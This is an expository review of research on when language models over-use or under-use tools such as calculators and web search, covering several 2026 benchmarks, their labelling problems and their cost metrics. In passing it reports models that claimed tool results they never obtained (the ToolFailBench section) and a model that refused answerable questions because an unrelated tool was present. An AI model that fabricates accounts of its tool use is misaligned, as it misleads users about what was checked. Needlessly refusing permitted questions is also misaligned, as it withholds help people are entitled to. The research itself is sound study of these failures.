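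Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, works this out for a closely related problem, choosing which of several models should answer a question. Knowing each model's success rate on a question gives only a range for the chance that at least one is right. If two models each succeed 85% of the time, that chance can be anywhere from 85%, when they always succeed and fail together, to 100%. A policy that has to choose a model before seeing the answers can do no better on each question than the highest success rate among the models.

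The open models ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token, so repeated runs give much the same answer. This hides the role of chance without removing it, because adding search results changes the prompt, and even useless results can make a borderline answer right or wrong.

Luck also affects the figures of 44% and 32%. Wu and colleagues sorted the requests by their scores without search, and an answer in the top band can only stay there or drop. Some answers probably reached the top band by luck and would have dropped on any second attempt. The three conditions don't include a second run without search, which would show how many of the 48 drops were due to searching.

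Differences between averages are much more reliable, because chance makes about as many answers wrong as it makes right. On the short factual questions, GPT-5.5 answered roughly 60 correctly only without search and 35 correctly only with it. If search made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Search therefore very likely lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy on these questions, even though their hindsight optimum is hard to interpret.

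### What repeated runs would fix

The model in the earlier example is right 85% of the time with or without search. If researchers ran each question ten times under each rule and picked the rule with the better average, the hindsight score would fall from 97.75% to about 91%. With fifty runs each, it would be about 88%. They could remove the rest of the error by choosing the rule on half of the runs and scoring it on the other half. The score would then average 85%, because luck in one half doesn't carry over to the other.

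Research on choosing between models suggests how large the error is in practice. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks and found that picking the best model for each question inflated accuracy by up to 8.7% when there were ten or fewer runs to pick from. Two models offer fewer chances to be lucky than 21, but *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) reports that the hindsight score for a single pair still ranged from 95.2% to 98.0%, depending on which run the researchers happened to keep.

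Some of the apparent gain is real, though. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) looks at how many times a model should attempt each science problem before taking a majority vote. Choosing the best number for each problem in hindsight seemed to raise a Qwen model's score by 14 points, and the paper estimates that 10 to 12 of those points were real. If tool use is similar, models could gain a good deal of accuracy by choosing better when to call tools, but less than the gap to the optimum suggests.

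Repeated runs also give a better measure of need, because a model that answers a question correctly once may have guessed. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran four small models ten times on each question without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even once. They then offered the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. Depending on the model, the decision whether to call the tool conflicted with need on 26.5% to 54% of the arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of the factual questions.

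The more common error also varied by task. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made needless calls on 38.2% of the problems and missed needed ones on 3.5%. On the factual questions, it made needless calls on 13.2% and missed needed ones on 17.9%. Over-calling therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model, and a result from one kind of task may not carry over to another.

One failure in ten runs is a strict threshold for deciding that a question needs a tool. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time still has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. The mismatch rates also compare the decision to call only with the model's unaided accuracy, so they don't show whether the missed calls would have helped.

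### SMART's overuse rate and training method

Qian and colleagues likewise compared only two conditions in *SMART*, one with no tool and one in which the model could choose. They define the overuse rate as

overuse rate = α × β,

where α is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly without tools, and β is the share of *those* on which it calls a tool anyway when it has one. With Python available on GSM8K, the rate was 66% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for Mistral-7B.

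The difference between the two models' overuse rates comes more from Mistral's weaker mathematics than from its restraint. Llama solved about 82% of the problems alone and Mistral only 51%, which puts β at roughly 80% for Llama and 60% for Mistral. So a model that improves at mathematics but keeps the same tool-calling habits will get a *worse* overuse rate.

Qian and colleagues also tested two agent systems built on GPT models, XAgent and AgentGPT, on 50 GSM8K problems that GPT-4o had solved without tools. They told the agents to use tools only if necessary. AgentGPT ran Python 16 times. XAgent ran Python 7 times and used the file system 35 times, sometimes to save results it had already saved. Saving files has little to do with doubts about arithmetic, so some of these unnecessary calls probably came from how the systems were built. The agents took about ten times as long as GPT alone.

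To reduce overuse, Qian and colleagues wrote training examples that mix steps a model can do from memory with steps it can't. A question might combine a long-settled fact with one that changes every month. GPT-4o broke each question into steps, marked which ones needed a tool, carried them out, and added a sentence to each step explaining why it did or didn't need one. The tools were Python, web search and a way to ask the user a question. Qian and colleagues then trained five models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, to reproduce these worked solutions.

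On average, the trained models made 24% fewer calls, and they scored 37% higher than the best alternative, which in some cases was the same model trained to reason without tools. The table compares the trained Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of questions with the same model when it simply had the tools and could choose whether to use them. The training data contained nothing from GSM8K or MINTQA, whose questions combine old and new facts.

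| Questions | Calls per question, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1.93 | 0.88 | 51.0% | 54.8% |
| Time (current facts) | 2.05 | 1.05 | 56.0% | 67.0% |
| GSM8K | 2.53 | 0.76 | 83.2% | 83.4% |
| MINTQA | 4.03 | 1.06 | 16.5% | 29.9% |

The training also corrected some under-calling. On vague requests that required clarification from the user, four of the five models asked more questions after training, and all five recovered more of the missing details. But fewer calls sometimes meant worse answers. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, halved its calls on MATH, and its score dropped from 76% to 69.8%.

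The number of calls can also fall with little change in the overuse rate. Llama's overuse rate on GSM8K fell from 66% to 38%, but on MATH it barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%, although calls per question more than halved. A question counts as overuse whether the model makes one needless call or five, so on MATH the training seems to have reduced the number of calls in runs with needless calls, but not the share of such runs.

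Qian and colleagues describe their models as self-aware, but they trained them on labels that came from GPT-4o and existing answer keys and didn't depend on what each model could do. A 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model learned from the same labels, even though the smaller one may fail at steps the larger one can do easily. The results show that a model can learn a sensible general rule about which kinds of step need a tool, which is useful but isn't the same as knowing its own limits.

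### When an unneeded tool is merely available

A tool can change a model's answers even when the model never calls it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 easy questions, first with no tool and then with a tool from the same subject area that could not answer the question. For example, a model with a tool for current weather had to name the layer of the atmosphere where most weather occurs. The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it available.

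The drop varied enormously between models, all of which date from 2024 or 2025:

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool available | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100% | 16.0% |

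Llama called the useless tool on three quarters of the questions, so over-calling may explain much of its loss. Flash-Lite rarely called it but still usually failed. For example, it could name the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed, but with the weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues suggest that such models treat the tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer. Consistent with this, scores were among the lowest when the tool and the question were most closely related, as when a model with a tool for definite integrals had to find an indefinite one. Flash-Lite would score very well on a benchmark that checked only whether the model avoided calling the irrelevant tool.

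Each model answered each question once per condition, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, belongs to the same family as three of the models. Neither limitation is likely to explain a drop of 76 points. Having only single runs is a bigger problem for another test, in which the model had already used the tool properly earlier in the conversation. That earlier use recovered 410 of the 1,056 lost answers but lost 232 others, and some of those changes might have appeared even if the same condition had been run twice.

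The effect also matters for the paired design. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a model that declines the tool then gets the request without any mention of the tool. In ordinary use, the tool's description stays in the prompt while the model answers. Their scores for models that choose whether to use the tool could therefore be too high for any model that behaves like Flash-Lite.

A short instruction undid most of the damage. It told the models that tools are optional and don't limit what they may answer, and that they should answer directly if the tool doesn't suit the question. Llama rose from 38% to 83.6% and Flash-Lite from 23.4% to 64.4%. Both also did better on questions that needed the tool. GPT-OSS 20B, which had hardly been affected, did worse on those questions. It called the needed tool 72.4% of the time instead of 94.4%, and its share of correct answers fell from 84.6% to 79.8%.

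## Benchmarks that fix in advance which tasks need a tool

Paired runs take at least two attempts at every task, and more if researchers want to separate skill from luck. Many benchmarks need only one attempt because each task is labelled beforehand as needing a tool or not. The model is offered a tool on every task. It has over-called if it uses the tool on a task labelled "no tool needed", and under-called if it answers directly on a task labelled "tool needed", so a single run gives both error rates. Huang and colleagues did this in 2023. The labels in the 2026 benchmarks are chosen more carefully, and the results depend heavily on their quality.

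### When2Tool

Sun and colleagues released When2Tool in May 2026. It has 18 simulated environments, each with its own small set of tools. The tools run locally, and a program checks the final answer, so the benchmark needs no LLM judge. Each of the three sources of need in the table has six environments, and each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks.

| Source of need | Easy task | Hard task |
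|---|---|---|
| Size of the calculation | 20 + 20 | Multiplying two numbers in the billions |
| Missing knowledge | The year of the first Moon landing | The year of the "Accord of Velmorath", an invented treaty |
| Length of the procedure | The output of a program that adds 2 and 3 | The output of a loop that runs 111 times |

They tested six models from 2024 and 2025: four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. With no instruction about how often to use tools, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Only one of the environments behind those tasks requires two calls, a search and then opening a document. Using tools on every easy task without repeating a call would therefore take about 800 calls, so Llama-3.3-70B was repeating calls on tasks it could have answered directly.

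Sun and colleagues next varied the instruction. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" saved an average of only 0.06 calls per task. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly had a much larger effect. The table shows the change from the neutral instruction for three of the models.

| Model | Tasks | Calls per task | Accuracy (points) | Points lost per call saved |
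|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Easy | −0.84 | −14.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard | −0.48 | −20.3 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Easy | −0.59 | −8.8 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Hard | −0.47 | −27.3 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Easy | −0.51 | +1.6 | none |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Hard | −0.34 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The last column is roughly the average utility of the calls the model gave up. On hard tasks, Qwen3-14B lost 0.58 of a right answer for each call it avoided, so the reduction would make sense only if avoiding a call were worth more than that. Sun and colleagues describe the reduction as indiscriminate, which is a little too strong. Across the six models, the instruction removed more calls from easy tasks (0.55 per task) than from hard ones (0.35), though many of the calls it removed were ones the models needed.

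Llama-3.3-70B is the exception. On the 2,250 single-step tasks, it made 4,377 calls under the neutral instruction and 3,431 when told to be sparing, and its accuracy rose by a point. Under the neutral instruction it averaged nearly two calls per task where one would do, so it could drop many of them without losing anything useful.

Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting had very uneven results. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. It described the calls it was going to make but almost never wrote one in the required format, and it completed only two valid calls on all 2,250 tasks. Its score was lower than the 42.7% it managed across the whole benchmark with no tools at all. Llama-3.3-70B failed in the same way and fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. These drops tell us little about the models' judgement of need, because the calls failed at a later stage. Reasoning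 first worked reasonably well for Qwen3-14B, which made 28% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points, or about 0.06 of a right answer per saved call. (The benchmark's other main finding, that a probe can predict need from a model's activations, belongs with the causes of over-calling.)

The three remaining environments chain three steps, so that the result of each step is the input to the next. Here Llama-3.3-70B seems to have called tools too rarely. It made 985 calls on 450 chains and got 62.4% right. When the instruction made tool use mandatory, it made 1,243 calls and got 77.8% right. But the instruction to use tools sparingly also raised the score, to 67.6% with only 347 calls, so the number of calls can't have been the whole problem. Perhaps the model often started a chain with tools and didn't finish it.

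### ToolFailBench

A model can also make the right tool call and then ignore the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests for this with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 require a tool, which returns an invented value that differs from what a model probably remembers. For example, a share-price tool might return $247.83 when the price in the training data is about $180, so a model that answers $180 has ignored the tool. The other 250 are control tasks, such as explaining how dollar-cost averaging works. The model has the same tools for these but should answer directly.

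A fixed set of rules and two LLM judges label each run by majority vote. On tasks that require a tool, a run can fail because the model skipped the call, ignored the result, or invented details the tool hadn't returned. On control tasks, any call is a failure. The table gives percentages for eight of the 19 models in the main comparison.

| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Invented output | Called on control tasks |
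|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.1 | 19.1 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.0 | 26.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

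Seventeen of the 19 models made almost no unnecessary calls (at most 1.6%) but skipped 12% to 29% of the required ones. Only the two Llama models called tools on most control tasks. Model size doesn't explain this, because Qwen2.5-72B is about as large as Llama-3.1-70B and made no unnecessary calls.

The near-zero over-calling rates show that most models follow a clear rule about when not to call a tool, but not whether newer models would over-call without one. Soni's finance prompt tells the model to answer conceptual questions directly, lists typical wordings such as "explain X" and "what is X", and says that calling a tool for them wastes the user's time. The prompts for the other fields have the same structure. A model can follow these instructions from a question's phrasing alone, without estimating what it knows.

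Each model's skip rate is best read as an upper limit on under-calling, because both judges are instructed to count a run as a skip whenever the expected tool is missing, even if the model called a different one. This may explain part of the odd result for Llama-3.1-8B, which called tools on nearly every control task but was counted as skipping a fifth of the required calls.

Two more models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no valid calls on the tasks that required one. Some of their answers still cited a tool by name and gave a plausible value. A user who saw only such an answer could not tell that the lookup never happened. Soni left both models out of the main comparison, partly because the software that reads Mistral's calls may have missed some.

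### When every tool on offer is irrelevant

Labels are easiest to defend for tasks where none of the tools can help. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely used benchmark that includes such tasks. EvalScope's guide to running the current version, *bfcl v4*, lists 1,124 of them among 5,106 items. In one group of 240, each request comes with a single unsuitable function, and the model passes if it doesn't call that function.

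Results on these tasks vary a lot. Zeng and colleagues reported in April 2026 that top-tier models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, correctly made no call 80.2% of the time on average, and open models 62.5%. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), models made calls on anywhere from 37 to 215 of the 240 requests. *Inference for Reasoning Models*, published in November 2026, has the newest figures, but the models it tested are small and fairly old. On a test of the same kind, Qwen3-8B correctly made no call 91.5% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 79% and Mistral-7B 46%. Mistral and Llama were almost equally good at writing correct calls when a call was appropriate, so that skill doesn't predict how often a model avoids unnecessary calls.

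Llama-3.1-8B's 79% seems inconsistent with its 98.4% rate of unnecessary calls in *ToolFailBench*. The prompts differ, but so do the tools, which in *ToolFailBench* belong to the same field as the question. Llama 3.3 70B also called a useless tool on three quarters of the questions in Paturi and colleagues' experiment, where the tool and the question shared a subject. These models may be fairly good at rejecting plainly irrelevant tools but poor at ignoring related ones they don't need. If so, a good score on irrelevant tools is little evidence that a model avoids redundant calls.

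A model can also get a perfect score here by never calling a tool. A fault in the scoring software can produce a high score too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes a reasoning model that wrote its calls in a format the scorer couldn't read. The scorer treated the unreadable calls as correct decisions not to use a tool and gave the model 97.5%.

### Always calling, never calling, and a tie

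Researchers usually address this by adding tasks that do need a tool and averaging the success rates on the two groups. They call this average balanced accuracy. The table below shows it for five imaginary models. The last column shows plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, when three quarters of the tasks need a tool, as in *ToolFailBench*.

| Model's habit | Right when a tool is needed | Right when no tool is needed | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy, 75% needing a tool |
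|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 100% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Never calls | 0% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Calls at random half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chooses, but leans towards calling | 90% | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| Chooses, but leans against calling | 70% | 90% | 80% | 75% |

Balanced accuracy is designed to give no credit for always calling a tool or never calling one. On plain accuracy, the model that always calls would score as high as one that chooses fairly well. But balanced accuracy is also the same 80% for a model that calls too often and one that calls too rarely, so benchmark authors should report both error rates next to it.

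Labels can also leak through the way tasks are set up. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) builds a call-or-abstain test from two BFCL categories and scores it with balanced accuracy. A later audit found that the model should abstain on all 508 tasks that offer a single tool, so a system trained on this data could learn to count the tools instead of reading the request.

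BFCL also contains a better-controlled comparison, which its official scoring leaves out. Some of its conversations include an ordinary request with one thing the model needs removed, such as the name of the share to buy or the function that places the order. The model should then ask for what is missing or explain the problem. The official scorer skips that turn, so a model loses no points there for guessing a share and buying it. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) matched 223 of these requests with their complete versions and checked whether each model attempted the action when it had everything it needed and held back when it didn't.

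OpenAI's gpt-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78% of the incomplete ones, for a balanced accuracy of 80.7%, the highest of seven models. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-Max practically tied, at 78.5% and 78.3%. Gemma acted on 97.8% of the complete requests but held back on only 59.2% of the incomplete ones, while the figures for Qwen were 89.7% and 66.8%. All seven models erred more often by acting without the missing piece than by failing to act. (The margins of error for the leading models overlap, so their order isn't settled.)

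The leaderboard's own scoring of the same incomplete requests ranked gpt-5.4 sixth of seven. When Liu and Han added one line telling it to act and not to ask, its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, but there was no detectable change in how well it told the two kinds of request apart. Tuning a model to this score could easily make it more reckless.

### Whose need?

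A fixed label is the same for every model, but models differ in which tasks they need a tool for. Sun and colleagues checked the difficulty levels in When2Tool by giving all six models the tasks without tools. On average, the models solved 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. But on the easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B scored 37% and Qwen3-32B scored 82.8%. When tools were available, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on the 750 easy single-step tasks. Many of those calls were probably justified, since it fails most easy tasks without tools, but under the fixed labels it appears to over-call on nearly every task.

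This also explains why Qwen3-4B lost 14.5 points on easy tasks when told to use tools sparingly. Without tools, it gets about a quarter of them wrong. Qwen3-32B solves 21.3% of the hard tasks without tools, so a test that requires a call on every hard task would be wrong on about one in five of them.

The gap is much wider between models of very different strength. Zeng and colleagues had models attempt each of 60 competition mathematics problems eight times without tools, and called a problem simple for a model if it was right in at least half of its attempts. Fifty problems were simple for DeepSeek-V3.2 and three for Llama-3.2-3B. Any fixed set of labels would therefore be wrong for one of the two models on at least 47 problems.

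Labels also go out of date as models improve. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks labelled as needing a tool and 100 labelled as not needing one, and a new model can reliably solve 30 of the tool tasks alone. If it calls a tool only on the other 70, every decision is correct, but the benchmark counts 30 missed calls and gives it a balanced accuracy of 85%. An equally able model that also makes the 30 redundant calls scores 100%. An old benchmark can therefore reward strong models for over-calling, and this distortion grows as models improve.

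Some labels will stay correct as models improve. A better model still can't recall the year of a treaty that Sun and colleagues invented, or a share price that Soni made up. Liu and Han's labels will also last, because a better model still can't know which share a customer wants if the customer doesn't specify it. Labels based on calculation or long procedures will become outdated. For example, When2Tool classes checking whether 104,729 is prime as a hard task, but that number is the ten-thousandth prime, and a large model may well have memorised it.

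A tool call may be the better choice even when a model can do the task alone. A reasoning model might trace a loop through 111 steps correctly but use thousands of tokens to do what a code tool does in a fraction of a second. A benchmark that labels tasks only by whether the model can do them without the tool would count the call to the code tool as unnecessary.

Benchmark labels can be kept current by first running every new model without tools, as Cheng and colleagues did with the four models they tested, but the resulting labels can be wrong. In Zeng and colleagues' data, only 360 of 1,319 school mathematics problems were labelled simple for Claude Haiku 4.5, against 1,092 for the far weaker Llama-3.2-3B. This suggests a fault in how the answers were collected or read rather than a real need for tools. The method also loses much of the saving in computation that made fixed labels attractive,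 because each model again has to attempt every task at least twice.

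## Searching when search does not help

Labeling a benchmark task "tool needed" assumes that the tool can supply what the model lacks. A calculator nearly always can, because a correctly entered calculation gives the correct number. But a search engine returns pages even when none of them contains the answer, and the pages may be outdated, wrong or about something else. Some questions have no answer to find, and the right response is to *abstain*, which means admitting that the answer is unknown, asking what the user meant or pointing out a mistake in the question.

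Each failed search is some evidence that there is nothing to find. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives a formula for an agent that looks for a missing detail in old records. Let *p* be the chance that the detail is there at all, and *a* the chance that one search finds it if it is. After *k* failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

*p* × *a* × (1 − *a*)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p* × (1 − *a*)ᵏ).

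If *p* and *a* are both 50%, the first search has a 25% chance of success. This falls to 17% after one failure, 10% after two, 6% after three and 3% after four. If the detail is worth 20 cents and a search costs one cent, the agent should stop after the fourth failure. The formula treats every search as a fresh attempt, but reworded queries to the same engine often miss for the same reason, so the real chance probably falls faster.

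### OverSearchQA

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverSearchQA, a set of 1,188 questions, half of which have no proper answer. Some of these are about things nobody knows ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"). Others rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The answerable questions are similar to the unanswerable ones in subject and length, so that a model can't tell them apart by style.

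They gave the questions to nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Kimi-K2 and Llama-3.3-70B, with and without a tool that searched Wikipedia. Each search returned three short passages, and a model could search up to ten times. The table shows the averages over the nine models.

| Type of question | Right answers, no search | Right answers, with search | Right abstentions, no search | Right abstentions, with search |
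|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7% | 60.2% | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | 50.8% | 65.3% | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing context | 73.8% | 80.6% | 27.7% | 22.0% |
| Average of the three | 55.1% | 68.7% | 54.1% | 47.7% |

Search raised scores by 13.6 points on answerable questions and lowered them by 6.4 on unanswerable ones. If both kinds of error matter equally, search helps overall unless more than about two thirds of the questions are unanswerable.

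Most of the lost abstentions come from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which abstained on 83.4% of the false-premise questions without search and on 33.7% with it. If Hermes3-3B is excluded, abstention falls by only about 2.5 points on average across all three question types, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. Search can still do striking damage in single cases. When asked for the coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 first replied that nobody has shown the city existed, but after one search it gave the latitude and longitude of a rock formation in Mauritania.

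A bigger problem is that the models rarely ask for missing context, even without a search tool. Instructions help a good deal with abstention in general. For six of the models, Xie and colleagues added a short warning that a question may be unanswerable, with permission to reply "I don't know". Abstention with search rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while right answers fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding worked examples raised abstention to 63.4%, though some closely resembled the test questions. Removing the search tool would have raised abstention in these six models to only about 52%.

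GPT-4o-mini graded the responses. Its grades matched a human's on 84 of 100 responses to unanswerable questions. In ten of the 16 disagreements, it counted an abstention where the human did not, so the true abstention rates are probably a little lower than the table shows.

### What the search returns

Xie and colleagues also replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages. Accuracy hardly changed, with right answers falling from 71.4% to 70.1% and abstentions from 50.2% to 50.1%. But the models used 3.6 times as many resources per correct response, which Xie and colleagues attribute to extra searching. With the open web, the models gave the most right answers (72.3%) and abstained least often (46.5%).

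Abstention varied much more with what the retrieved passages contained. The six models abstained on only 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions when every passage seemed to support some answer, but on 89% to 99% when every passage indicated that the question had no answer. Passages of the second kind made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions, because people mostly write down what they know. The comparison may exaggerate their effect, since a model may already recognise a question's flaw if it is well documented. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial passages of this kind per question to the collection, abstention rose by just 3.6 points, perhaps because searches seldom returned them.

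Earlier turns in a conversation also affected GPT-4o-mini. A run of answerable questions made it less likely to abstain on a final unanswerable one, while after a run of unanswerable questions it abstained about as often or slightly more. The cost per correct response rose in both cases, partly because the model was processing a longer conversation.

A search tool could also report when it fails. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested this with 557 answerable questions, after removing every passage containing an answer from the search index. The tool either returned irrelevant passages as usual or reported that it had found no reliable results. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 24.4% of the questions when the tool returned irrelevant passages and on 83.7% when it reported failure. Their wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%.

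The message had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Their abstention rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, and they answered from memory instead. This had some justification, because they got more than a third of the questions right with no supporting passage. But with the usual tool they also gave wrong or hedged answers to as many as 46% of the questions, so whether they should have abstained depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A system prompt instruction to say "unknown" when they had no evidence raised their abstention rate to 17.3%.

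The experimenters sent these messages knowing that the answer was missing. A simple automatic detector, tuned to reject at most 5% of answerable questions, sent Qwen3-8B the message on only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other.

### Tokens Per Correctness

To compare costs, Xie and colleagues define Tokens Per Correctness (TPC). Over a whole set of questions,

TPC = (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) / number of correct responses.

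A right answer and a right abstention both count as correct, and a lower TPC is better. Suppose a model answers 100 questions without search, reading 100 tokens and writing 150 for each. This counts as 175 per question, or 17,500 in all. If 50 responses are correct, the TPC is 350. With one search per question, the model reads 1,000 tokens and still writes 150, which counts as 900 per question, or 90,000 in all. If 60 responses are now correct, the TPC is 1,500.

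The searches in this example may well have been worth making, even though TPC more than quadrupled and Xie and colleagues treat a rising TPC as a sign of over-searching. The searches added ten correct responses for 72,500 tokens, or 7,250 tokens each. At the Opus 5.5 output price, that is about 14 cents per additional correct response, so the searches were worth making if a correct response is worth more than that. Like other ratio scores, TPC leaves out the value of a correct response. It also leaves out waiting time and counts a confident wrong answer and a needless "I don't know" as equally bad.

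The charge of 500 tokens per search is questionable as well. Xie and colleagues derive it from a price of $5 per 1,000 searches and 60 cents per million output tokens, but those prices make a search worth about 8,300 tokens. With that charge, the TPC in the example would be about 14,500. (By coincidence, 500 is exactly right for Opus 5.5 with Anthropic's search tool, where a search costs one cent and a million output tokens cost $20.)

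TPC is most informative when accuracy has stopped rising. Xie and colleagues let o4-mini use its own web search and varied the maximum number of searches. Overall accuracy was 57.4% with no searches, 60.9% with up to three and 60.1% with up to 19. Raising the limit from three to 19 increased TPC from about 4,700 to 9,100 without improving overall accuracy.

### Needless searches, excess trust and poor planning

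Guo, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Tool Trap*, presented at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, look at what agents do with web pages as well as how often they fetch them. They gave ten models 1,500 questions on culture, technology, medicine, the environment and finance, and measured three faults:

- *Needless search*: how often a model searched although its own knowledge was enough.
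- *Excess trust*: the share of false information among the search results that ended up in the answer.
- *Poor planning*: the difference between the number of steps the model took and the number an expert took.

| Model | Needless search | Excess trust | Difference in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24.8% | 28.0% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 34.9% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.5% | 37.9% | 3.1 |
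| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.3% | 58.7% | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.9% | 67.7% | 4.7 |

Models that made more needless searches also tended to accept more false information. Words suggesting that something might have changed could trigger a search even for a settled fact. The planning measure is crude, because an agent that takes as many steps as the expert gets a perfect score even if every step is wrong.

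Guo and colleagues tried a separate remedy for each fault on Qwen2.5-72B. To reduce needless searching, they trained the model on 10,000 pairs of responses, one with tools and one without. Training favoured the response without tools if the two answers were identical, and the one with tools otherwise. Needless searches fell by 7.2 points. To reduce excess trust, they made the model give more weight to text on a page that matched the search terms, and the rate of excess trust fell by 12.4 points. Breaking each question into smaller ones that build on each other reduced the gap between the model's number of steps and the expert's by 1.4. Combining the three remedies gave similar improvements.

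The training rule rewards a search whenever the answer changes, even from right to wrong. The three-page paper reports neither accuracy nor missed searches, so the trained model may have stopped making some searches it needed. False pages remain a problem for more elaborate agents. *DRNoise* (2026) adds one plausible document with a wrong answer to an otherwise truthful collection, and finds that research agents often fail to check it against the underlying records.

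### The case against searching less

A model that searches less will miss more changes in the world. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested eight models on events after the models' training data ended, mostly deaths and departures from office. They wrote two requests for each event. One asked about it directly, for instance whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, was alive. The other asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword, and a model failed if it recommended Hoare. The table shows how often three models responded correctly to the requests about deaths when using their own search tools, at low and high reasoning effort.

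| Model | Asked directly, high effort | Not asked, low effort | Not asked, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 58.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 57.5% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 54.0% | 87.5% |

The models could find the news easily but often didn't look. Phukan and colleagues repeated the test with a shared search tool that logged every query, and told the models to search before answering anything time-sensitive. Opus 4.7 still made no search on 23% of the foreword-style requests about deaths at high effort. When it made at least two searches, it was right 78% of the time, close to the other models. All the models would probably be right more often in ordinary use, because the test included only requests for which the model named the person in all three attempts without search.

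More reasoning effort helped mainly by making the models search. With the shared tool, GPT-5.4 rose from 35.5% to 94.5% on these requests, and at high effort it typically made 16 queries per request. On OverSearchQA, raising o4-mini's effort from low to high nearly tripled its TPC and increased its share of correct answers by half a point. A developer who tuned search on questions like those in OverSearchQA would probably cut some of the queries that revealed the deaths.

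The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions about news from November 2025 and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions. On news questions without a year or a word such as "recent", their rates fell to 82% and 77%. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions and got 38 of those 39 right. Of the 152 it didn't search for, it got 20 wrong and answered "not enough information" on 90, even though it could have searched.

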